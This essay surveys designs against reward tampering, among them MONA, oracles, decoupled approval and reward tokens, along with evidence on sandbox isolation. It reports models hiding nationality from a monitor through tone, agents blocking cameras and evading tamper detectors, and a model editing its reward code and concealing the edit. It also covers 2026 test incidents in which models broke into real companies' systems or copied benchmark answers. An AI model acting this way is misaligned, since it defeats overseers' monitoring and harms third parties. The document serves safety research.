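The second experiment was about getting information past a monitor. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

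With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor hardly ever objected. The model had learned to convey nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher, it wrote that her income and expenses gave her a very low debt-to-income ratio, which sounds favourable. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that the same expenses left very little disposable income, and that this extremely low margin "needs careful consideration". Changing the nationality on applications greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but didn't affect the MONA model's, so only the ordinary model was relying on nationality. Each method had five training runs.

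The third experiment is the closest to reward tampering. An agent on a grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It gets 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can cheat by pushing one box in front of the camera, which lets it get both boxes into the hole. Doing the job honestly in n steps earns

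1 − 0.01n

and cheating in m steps earns

2 − 0.01m

Cheating therefore earns more reward unless it takes at least 100 more steps. The public version of the task allows only 50 steps, so cheating always earns more there. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the job well. But even when the approval was very noisy, the agent did the job without cheating at some planning distance.

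### Where the approval comes from

MONA works only if the overseer approves actions because they look useful, without waiting to see how they turn out. In a test on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues broke this condition by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and using the result as the approval for the rewritten application. The cheating came back, with the model learning to hint at nationality in a way that the fixed copy picked up.

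This makes MONA hard to combine with the way companies train coding agents. Amazon's and Huawei's systems reward an outcome, the final test result. Under MONA, a human or automated overseer would have to judge each edit as the agent made it. An agent that rewrote a test file would gain only if the overseer approved of that edit, and passing the tests later would add nothing to the reward for it. But if the whole task counted as one step, rewriting the tests would be a single-step trick, which MONA does not prevent. In the programming experiment, for example, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

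The agent also keeps an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval through the action being judged. With MONA, an operator would be safer from persuasion spread over many steps, but not from one very persuasive message. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. They add that MONA only removes an incentive, so a model that had learned elsewhere to favor cheating might still cheat over several steps.

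A drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good plans that its overseer can't recognise as good. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once played a move that experts took for a blunder until it won the game, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced it. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the day, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. They intended it for future systems whose tricks nobody would be able to detect.

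A later test used only the grid with the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the original contrast between the two kinds of agent and then tried other sources of approval, including a classifier that had learned to predict outcomes. The agents trained on learned approval didn't go back to blocking the camera, but they also hadn't been trained well enough to push boxes into the hole properly, so the result is weak evidence about whether a more capable agent would cheat.

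## Can the reward be made independent of the agent's influence on its judges?

Under MONA, an agent can still win over its overseer with one very persuasive message, and BoMAI's operator is locked in with an AI that can gain from manipulating him. Stronger isolation doesn't help, because a judge has to see the work. Several other designs change how an agent's actions determine its reward, to try to make the reward depend on how good the work is but not on whatever else the agent does to the person or program judging it.

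### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume as a worst case that at least one of a question-answering oracle's possible answers would persuade people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle will then give that answer.

Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. Usually, it gets a reward of 0 and the system shuts it down before anyone sees the answer. But with a small probability, say 1%, an "erasure" happens. The system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see how things turn out and scores the answer automatically. So

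reward = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity the oracle has to predict, and o is its answer. S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to an honest forecast. One such rule is −(F − o)², and with it

expected reward = −0.01 × [variance of F if erased + (E[F | erased] − o)²]

The oracle can't affect the variance, because nobody reads an erased answer and so F doesn't depend on it. The other term is smallest when o = E[F | erased], so the best answer is the forecast that would be right if nobody read it. A manipulative answer gets no extra reward when people read it, because the reward is then 0 whatever they do, and it is less accurate when they don't.

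Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, they reacted to it:

profit = 0.7 × (profit if nobody had seen the prediction) + 0.6 × prediction

If a company would have made 6 without a prediction, publishing a prediction of 6 leads it to make 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because publishing that prediction would make it come true. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, and its error fell to zero only on unread predictions.

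So the published answers are wrong whenever reading them changes the outcome. This is an advantage for warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prevent from coming true.

The bigger problem is that the oracle learns nothing from 99 questions in 100. Collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions, and people never see those 1,000 answers. If erasures happened half the time, 2,000 questions would be enough, but people would lose half the answers. They can't simply put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen once people have read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the agent uses for planning, so people would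 not lose any real answers.

The question also needs an answer that a program can check without anyone acting on the oracle's advice. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the oracle's answer is erased.

This design still needs isolation. An erased answer must not leak, and the oracle must not be able to influence the random draw. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that nobody can manipulate the automatic scorer. BoMAI's problem with stored rewards also applies here. An oracle that believed its reward was whatever number ended up in memory might use a published answer to persuade someone to overwrite the 0.

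A coding agent in training is already in a situation much like an erasure, because usually a program scores its patch and nobody reads it. This removes most of the agent's opportunity to influence people, but the patch can still tamper with the scoring program.

### Ten bits of influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, gets a reward for every answer but has to choose from a fixed list that its designers consider safe. The list leaves out the answer that would get the oracle released. A list of 1,024 answers gives the oracle log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of influence.

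Suppose the list consists of 1,024 company shares and the question is which will do best over the next week. The reward could be

reward = (1,024 − rank) / 1,023

so the best share earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Here people read the answer and act on it before the reward is settled, which lets the oracle gain by changing the outcome. To simplify, say that it earns 1 for naming the best share and 0 otherwise. If it stays silent, share A has a 30% chance of coming top and share B has 10%. Naming A attracts a few buyers and raises its chance to 35%, while naming B starts a rush that raises B's chance to 60%. The oracle does better to name B, although A was the better prediction.

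Ten bits are therefore enough to influence the reward, even if they are too few to persuade anyone to open the box. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle answers.

Several short answers can also add up to a dangerous long one. Suppose designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but need a 10-bit answer. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked all 1,024 combinations. If people can't score either half until they have both, the two oracles could each supply half of a message that gets them released. To prevent this, designers can verify and reward the first half before starting the second oracle. For the same reason, each oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer.

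Some questions have no obvious way to score the answer. For the question of which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice alongside a randomly chosen project and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. They allow this comparison to be entirely subjective, but then the oracle earns the most reward by choosing the project that will most impress the judges, which may not be the most valuable one.

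### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Neither oracle can do a job that takes many actions in the world. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a design for agents that take such actions. As in MONA, the supervisor's rating of an action accounts for its later consequences, and the agent considers only the current step.

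One safeguard would be for the agent to describe each action and wait for a rating before carrying it out. A tampering action would then come too late to change its own rating, but the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval avoids this delay by having the agent draw two actions independently from its current policy (its probabilities of choosing each action). The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and training uses the rating only to adjust the probability of the rated action.

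In one of Uesato and colleagues' examples, an agent has two actions. The supervisor rates honest work at 1 and tampering at 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. If the agent currently picks each action half the time, the average ratings it receives are:

| | Rating for honest work | Rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks about the action it takes | 1 | 10 |
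| The agent asks about an independent action | 6 | 5 |

With independent draws, tampering inflates both ratings by an average of 5, so honest work stays ahead by its true margin of 1. More generally, if c is the amount that tampering adds and g is the direction that makes the queried action more likely, the average update is

E[(true rating + c) × g] = E[true rating × g] + E[c] × E[g]

The last term is zero because E[g] is zero: making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount.

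An agent can learn to tamper even when the action it asks about is drawn independently of the action it takes. During training, an agent often asks about tampering in the same periods when it often tampers, so ratings for tampering tend to arrive when ratings are inflated. In Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, this can teach the agent to tamper. Uesato and colleagues corrected for it by giving larger updates to actions the agent rarely asks about. With the correction, the agent favoured honest work more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs of the two-action example. Without it, the agent did so in only 15 runs, and in none when it asked about the action it took.

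The proof assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. If an agent puts its supervisor in a generous mood, all ratings go up and no action gains an advantage. But if it persuades the supervisor that flattery is a virtue, ratings go up for flattery in particular. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising. They think the assumption is too strong for many real situations, but suspect the method could still work if the agent rarely takes such actions.

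This is a serious weakness for coding agents. A grader that runs tests has to execute the patch it scores, and a patch with a planted test-configuration file raises only its own score. Choosing which patch to score independently of what the agent did in its sandbox wouldn't help, because the tampering is in the patch.

### What happened in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated world from Kumar and colleagues. REALab stores feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push or carry. Moving one block changes the next reading, while moving the other changes the next reading and every one after it.

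In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, sent through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
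| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, matched that rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from using approval and counting only the current step. Agents with plain approval mostly collected apples, and tampered when their route brought them close to the blocks.

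The secure channel, which shows what perfect isolation could achieve, gave the highest score. Kumar and colleagues also report that when the blocks were too far from the apples, agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering, so the researchers had to adjust the distance to study it. Even imperfect separation can therefore keep an agent from learning to tamper, at least when its job doesn't bring it near the reward path.

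The tampering detector did badly for a different reason. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Each of these results is an average over only two training runs, except the ordinary agent's tampering rate, which varied by 20 percentage points across three. The supervisor was a neural network that had learned from the true rewards, and no agent could flatter it. A second task provides no evidence for decoupling, because the supervisor there had learned to disapprove of tampering, and plain approval was enough to reduce tampering to 1%, from 68% with ordinary reward.

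### Judging the future by today's reward function

Decoupled approval changes which action the feedback is about, while current-reward-function optimisation changes how the agent evaluates its plans. An ordinary agent that plans to rewrite its reward function expects the new function to score everything that follows. An agent using this approach instead scores every imagined future with the function it has today. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's designs for programs that can rewrite their own code.

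In their grid of rocks and diamonds, suppose the settings are correct (+1 for diamonds, −1 for rocks) and the grid holds one diamond and two rocks. The agent could flip the rock setting to +1 and collect everything:

score by the changed function = 1 + 2 = 3

score by today's function = 1 − 2 = −1

Collecting only the diamond scores 1 under the current reward function. An ordinary agent therefore flips the setting, while an agent that plans with the current function leaves the setting alone and collects the diamond.

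The problem is harder when today's function is wrong. If the settings reward rocks and the user would change them to reward diamonds, an agent that foresees the correction expects to collect diamonds later, which is a loss under today's function. It will therefore avoid the user and collect rocks. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans as if today's function would govern all its later actions too. A correction then makes no difference to its plans, so it has no reason to avoid one. It walks past the user on its way, gets the corrected settings and collects the diamond. But unlike the agent that foresees changes, it has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents either.

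This works only if the reward function has no direct effect on the world and scores the situation rather than the function's own settings. If other people can read the function, for example, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The agent also needs a model of the world and a reward function it can apply to imagined situations. REALab couldn't test the idea because its blocks store a single number, not a whole function.

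Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested a practical version. When an agent gets a reward that its own estimate didn't predict, their program makes two copies of the agent and trains only one on the new experience. It then uses the agent's current estimate of reward to score how each copy would behave, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

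They tried this on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten training runs each. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a switch made each rock appear worth +10. The ordinary agents learned to exploit such flaws, while the protected ones did about as well at the intended tasks as agents trained on the true reward. A simpler method, which never updated the agent's first reward estimate, also did as well in five of the seven tasks but failed where that estimate contained errors.

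The protected agents first needed some experience without reward hacking, or they couldn't tell a true reward from a false one. In the grid worlds, they got this experience in copies with the exploit removed. In one grid, 300 training steps in the safe copy were enough in every run, but without any, the protected agent did no better than an ordinary one. So this method depends on something like isolation early in training, although it may not later.

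### When the reward function gets false information

Using today's reward function doesn't help if its input is false. In the version of the grid with a camera, an agent that imagines covering the lens with pictures of diamonds will find that today's function gives this future a high score. Using today's function gives the agent a reason to reject changes to the function, but covering the lens doesn't change it.

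Opryshko and colleagues encountered this problem in a grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. The agent can put a bucket on its head, which makes every tomato look watered. Their method prevented the agent from using the bucket only when they gave the method a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes.

Everitt and colleagues therefore treat false input as a separate problem and discuss two remedies. One is a rule that bases the reward on everything the agent has done and seen, so that the agent gets no reward after visiting the square that covers the lens. In principle, such a rule always exists if some fixed plan does the job reliably, because the rule could reward only that plan. But designers who already knew the plan could program it directly.

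The more practical remedy is Hibbard's proposal to score the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. It could work in the grid because adding a fifth picture clears the lens. The agent may then see the real diamonds again, so keeping track of them helps a model trained to predict its observations.

The reward function also has to interpret those beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in a situation as (0.9, 0.1), while an updated model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite of what it rewarded before. Everitt and colleagues propose that the agent plan as if it would keep both today's model and today's reward function. This doesn't help with a task whose success never shows up in anything the agent observes, because the agent's beliefs can't contain that information either.

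### Tokens that an AI can't forge

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to collect cryptographic reward tokens, which are secret strings of numbers that the designers generate before they build the AI. The AI can recognise a valid string but can't produce one. People store the strings somewhere secure, hand them out while the AI cooperates, and destroy them if it tries to seize them.

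Forgery can be made extremely hard. A 256-bit string has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values, so finding a particular one at a billion billion guesses a second would take about 10⁵¹ years on average, if the cipher has no flaw.

But a stolen token is just as valid as an earned one, because the check depends only on the number. An AI that broke into the store could copy a token without guessing its number. It could also threaten or bribe the person who hands out the tokens. The threat to destroy the tokens discourages only thefts that someone would notice. The AI could also get tokens without stealing them, by fooling the person with work that only looks good.

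The AI might also rewrite the program that checks its tokens to accept any number. Cryptography alone wouldn't remove the incentive to do this, but planning with today's reward function would, since today's checker would still reject the fakes.

A similar idea could protect the messages that a grader sends to the training program in today's systems. If the grader signed its results with a secret key, an agent without the key couldn't forge them. But the signature would still be valid if the agent had tampered with the tests and the grader had signed the wrong result.

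### From small agents to large models

The published experiments on these designs used small systems. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the agents in the other tests operated in grids and games or controlled simulated robots. Bostrom's tokens were a thought experiment.

The closest test on a large language model appears to be MONA's loan experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one variant, approval was based on a fixed copy's decision, and the cheating came back. Farquhar and colleagues describe this variant as conceptually related to decoupled approval, but it isn't a direct test, because the rating was for the action the model had actually taken. It does show that separating the model from its own later decisions isn't enough if the rating still depends on an outcome the model can influence.

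A direct test would need a supervisor who can rate actions that nobody has carried out. Uesato and colleagues expect people to find this harder than rating what they have seen happen. The test would also give up much of the convenience of training on coding tasks, where a program can run the code and check whether it works.

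## Do the walls hold in practice?

Most of these designs depend on a barrier. BoMAI needs a sealed room, the counterfactual oracle needs its erased answers to stay secret, and the agent that scored best in REALab received its reward through a secure channel. Real barriers have a mixed record. Electronic circuits have responded to influences their designers overlooked, a computer worm has crossed an air gap, and in 2026 AI models reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. But few of these failures produced a false score.

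### Cells with no wire to the output

Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes a circuit that no engineer designed. A string of 1,800 bits set the wiring and functions of 100 cells on a programmable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or other timing components. A computer started with 50 random strings, tried each one on the real chip, and bred the next 50 mainly from the better scorers, with small random changes.

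The score measured how differently the circuit's output responded to the two tones:

score = 1/10 × | k₁ × (total reading for 1 kHz) − k₂ × (total reading for 10 kHz) |

With k₁ and k₂ both set to 1, a useless circuit that copied its input straight to its output scored above zero, because the measuring equipment's readings for the two tones differed by about 0.7%. That small difference was enough to trap the search. Thompson removed the loophole by choosing k₁ and k₂ to correct for the difference.

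After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible errors. Thompson then froze its cells at constant values and found that it needed only 32 of them, some of which had no path to the output through the chip's wiring. One cell's result wasn't sent anywhere, yet freezing that cell severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

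This circuit got its score by doing the task as intended, so it is evidence about whether walls hold, not about reward tampering. Neither a wiring diagram nor a sandbox's list of permissions covers every way that one part of a machine can affect another.

Long testing and a finely graded score helped the search find these effects, though. It tested 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations, at five seconds per circuit, which comes to about two weeks of continuous testing. The score rewarded tiny improvements, whereas earlier attempts failed when it measured only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold. A coding agent's pass-or-fail reward would likewise give a blind search little guidance, although a language model can reason about its surroundings, which Thompson's circuits could not do.

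The circuit was also fragile, making errors outside the 10°C range in which it had evolved. Moving it to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, and the population took another 100 generations to recover perfect performance. An agent that relied on a physical accident like this might lose it whenever its sandbox started on a different machine.

### The evolved radio

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, reported in 2002 on a similar experiment that did produce false scores. The aim was to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady repeating signal, from ten transistors. The target frequency was 25 kHz, and the score was

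score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output and f is its average frequency. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds. The second term is largest when the frequency is steady and on target. A circuit with a frequency of 60 Hz or less scored only a, so that the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply wouldn't count as oscillation.

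Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory, using the metal tracks of the circuit board as an aerial. The signals fluctuated but were steady enough over two milliseconds to score well.

The score was meant to measure whether a circuit could oscillate, but it measured a signal from a nearby computer instead, because the formula doesn't depend on where the signal comes from. The designers had ruled out one stray signal, the mains hum, but hadn't thought of the PCs.

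In AI terms, this is reward gaming, because the equipment measured the output correctly and the flaw was in what the formula rewarded. A metal cage around the circuit would have kept out the radio signals, but the formula would still have rewarded a strong output even if it was noise. Layzell had included the reward for strong output on purpose, because the search hadn't got started when the formula rewarded only oscillation.

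In some of Layzell's earlier experiments, the circuits relied on the oscilloscope that was measuring them for an electrical path to zero volts, and they stopped working when someone unplugged it. Anyone who judged such a circuit by its trace on the screen would have concluded that it worked, which was true only while the oscilloscope was connected.

A cage can't prevent this, because an instrument has to touch a circuit to measure its voltage. This is a physical example of the argument that a grader can't be completely cut off from what it grades. But designers can deal with the remaining contact, in this case by checking the circuit again with the oscilloscope unplugged.

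### Air gaps between people

The standard example of a crossed air gap is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. The worm could spread on USB sticks, so it could get in if someone carried an infected stick into the plant.

One version of Stuxnet also recorded normal sensor readings and played them back to the plant's operators while it disrupted the machines. If the operators had been grading the control system on those readings, they would have given it full marks. This resembles an agent forging the log that its grader reads. The air gap around the plant didn't prevent the false readings, because the sensors, the worm and the operators' screens were all inside it.

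Researchers have also studied covert channels that don't need anyone to carry anything. They have sent data out of isolated computers through heat, fan noise, blinking lights and stray radio waves, much as Bostrom imagined an AI turning its processor into a transmitter. Most of these demonstrations need malicious software on the sending computer and a nearby receiver set up to pick up the signal. A spy can provide both, but an AI trying to change its reward would usually have only the sending end, because a grading program that doesn't detect these signals won't change a mark in response to them.

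Picking up a signal is easier than getting another machine to act on one. The circuits in Layzell's laboratory only had to amplify what the PCs already gave off. An isolated agent might in the same way learn something it wasn't supposed to know, such as the answers to a test. To overwrite a stored reward, it would need something outside its enclosure to act on its signal.

Covert channels are also slow compared with the channel a grader has to leave open. At one bit a second, sending 1,000 characters would take more than two hours, while a coding agent can openly submit that much in a single patch. If someone carried the patch across an air gap on a USB stick, any test-configuration file the agent had planted in it would cross too, with permission. The score would then have to come back across the gap. An air gap can stop the agent from accessing the grading machine directly, but what happens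 when that machine runs the patch depends on the grader.

### AI sandboxes in 2026

Several AI companies reported in 2026 that their models had got onto the internet during tests. In some cases the model overcame a barrier, and in others it used a connection that people had left open by mistake.

In April, Anthropic described a test in which a simulated user told the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from its sandbox and then contact the researcher in charge. According to the company's account, quoted in Futurism, the model got out, reached the internet through a system that was supposed to connect to only a few services, and emailed the researcher. This is good evidence that the model could escape that sandbox. But it was following instructions, so the test is little evidence of whether it would have left without being told to, and no evidence of whether it would go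 after its reward.

In July, OpenAI's models also circumvented controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other.

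Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction on this point, noting that according to Anthropic the models did not "escape". Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious. The four incidents were as follows:

| Claude model | What it reached | What it did about signs that the target was real |
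|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, an early version | Systems belonging to third parties | Broke in after it had been unable to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company's login details and several hundred rows of its data | Recognised the company as real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran malicious software it had published, and a security company's database | Kept saying that it was in a simulation |
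| An internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic at first said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which seemed to have mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. It changed its mind after a longer investigation. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 admitted more readily that it might do harm, but it continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous.

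Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That is plausible, since the models went out through an open connection and didn't have to break anything to reach it. Clearer instructions could probably have reduced the damage even with the connection open. The original instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, and when researchers added hints that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often.

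Meta's incident, which became public on 5 August, had the same cause. Its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The News reported that Irregular called it the same problem that Anthropic had already disclosed and denied that it was a "sandbox escape". Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) likewise distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the OpenAI case, in which an agent used a previously unknown flaw.

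Google knew about three cases of its own in July but didn't disclose them until a newspaper asked in September. Willison (2026) recounts that in each case the model ended the intrusion after inferring that it was inside a real company's systems. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also reported unauthorised behaviour in its tests, but no wall failed there because it had given the models internet access on purpose.

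The incidents don't show how often a model will use a hole in its sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested this at Anthropic by giving Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help with the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026).

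These rates come from scenarios designed to tempt the model, so they are probably higher than in ordinary work. They are still high enough that a developer shouldn't count on a model to ignore a hole. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Anthropic has also removed some of the opportunity to reach outside. By October it had cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

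### Which of these failures produced a false score

*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes the incident most relevant to reward, which was also the least damaging. Frontier Security, an American company, was testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a capture-the-flag benchmark. Frontier thought the sandbox blocked the internet, but its settings allowed connections to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The benchmark's official files, including the solutions, were on GitHub, and the model downloaded them and read the answer.

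After Frontier made the incident public, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Kimi K3 "broke out" but hadn't tried to breach other companies' websites. Frontier had built its sandbox with free software from the AI Security Institute, and called the open connection a leak. The institute replied that users are responsible for configuring the software, but on either account somebody had left the connection open.

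Kimi K3 found the right answer without solving the problem, so a grader that checked only the answer would have passed it. The model didn't need to touch the grader or the stored result. Blocking its connection to GitHub would have stopped it, and Huawei's training system has a firewall for the same reason. So blocking outside access can sometimes keep a score meaningful, even when the grader itself is secure.

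Since this was an evaluation, the result didn't train the model. In training, the copied answer would have earned the same reward as a real solution. Even in an evaluation, Paganini (2026) points out in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, a benchmark's published pass rates could measure network settings instead of skill.

The Claude incidents did far more harm to other people, but they are weaker evidence about reward because the models were trying to complete a task that would be scored, not to change the score. The companies Claude attacked had nothing to do with the exercises, so breaking into them couldn't supply the missing flags. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had any goal beyond the exercises, and in some cases the models tried to stop.

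Both cases fit the earlier arithmetic about hopeless tasks, in which an agent that expects no reward from honest work gives up none by trying something else. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target before it turned to the real company, and the internal research model looked for alternatives because it couldn't reach its target at all. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but developers can easily check that each test has a solution inside the sandbox. Anthropic has since added an exercise without such a solution to its safety tests to see what its models do.

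Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, which included records from training, is reassuring about models reaching the outside world. But its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. A model that stayed in its sandbox and edited the tests might not have left any such sign, so the search is weak evidence of how often that happened.

One of Anthropic's follow-up tests is more relevant to reward. The company ran new monitors over the transcripts of the incidents, including some that check a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors that read reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated and nobody was being harmed. They played no part in any reward, but an AI grader that read the same reasoning could make the same mistake, and the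 text would reach it through a channel its designers built for that purpose. Anthropic's other new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

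## What do models do when the grader is within their reach?

Even a perfectly sealed sandbox can leave the reward exposed, because the grader is often inside it with the agent. The tests, timer or scoring script may be stored near the code the agent is supposed to edit. Researchers have measured what models do in this situation since 2024, and more recently how much locking the grader helps.

### Why graders share the agent's workspace

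Developers put the grader within the agent's reach mostly because it's convenient. To test a program, a grader needs the same packages, settings and data files that the program uses, and the agent's sandbox already has them. The agent also needs some tests to check its own work, since few programmers could fix a bug without running anything. If the task is to make a program faster, the score comes from a timer, which has to run where the program runs.

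This problem is particularly bad in machine-learning tasks. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) describes a typical layout in which one folder holds a script that trains a model, a script that evaluates it and the data for both. The agent is supposed to raise the evaluation score by changing the training script. But if it can edit any file in the folder, it can also change the evaluation script to raise the score without improving the model.

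Huawei's training system reduces the risk by withholding its tests until the agent has stopped, and Amazon's does so by grading in a second sandbox. Both precautions take time and engineering effort, so a developer may skip them if nobody expects the agent to tamper with the grader.

### From flattery to editing the reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a language model that had learned to cheat in small ways would go on to tamper with its own reward. The researchers trained the model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. Early on, the model earned reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later task, it could earn reward by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished.

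In the last task, the model could access a version of its own training code and edit the part that computed its reward. The researchers never trained it on this task and only recorded what it did, so any tampering had to come from what it had learned earlier.

The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of them, it also altered a file to hide what it had done. A control model trained only to be helpful, without the earlier tasks, never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference.

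The researchers then tried to stop the tampering. Training the model to be harmless did not significantly change how often it tampered. Training it not to flatter reduced tampering a lot, but it still tampered more often than the control.

Anthropic was careful not to claim much about the models in use at the time. The researchers had rewarded dishonesty on purpose, told the model that it was in training, and given it a private scratchpad for making plans. They also put no barrier around the reward code. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well isolation works. It does give developers a reason to protect the graders of easy tasks as well as important ones, because a model that learns to cheat on a checklist may later try the same thing on a different grader.

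### Models that nobody had taught to cheat

By 2025, researchers could see this behaviour without a special curriculum. That June, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported reward hacking by several frontier models. A LessWrong post, *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, adapted one of METR's tasks along with three other scenarios and ran them on five models. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often even when told not to. Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

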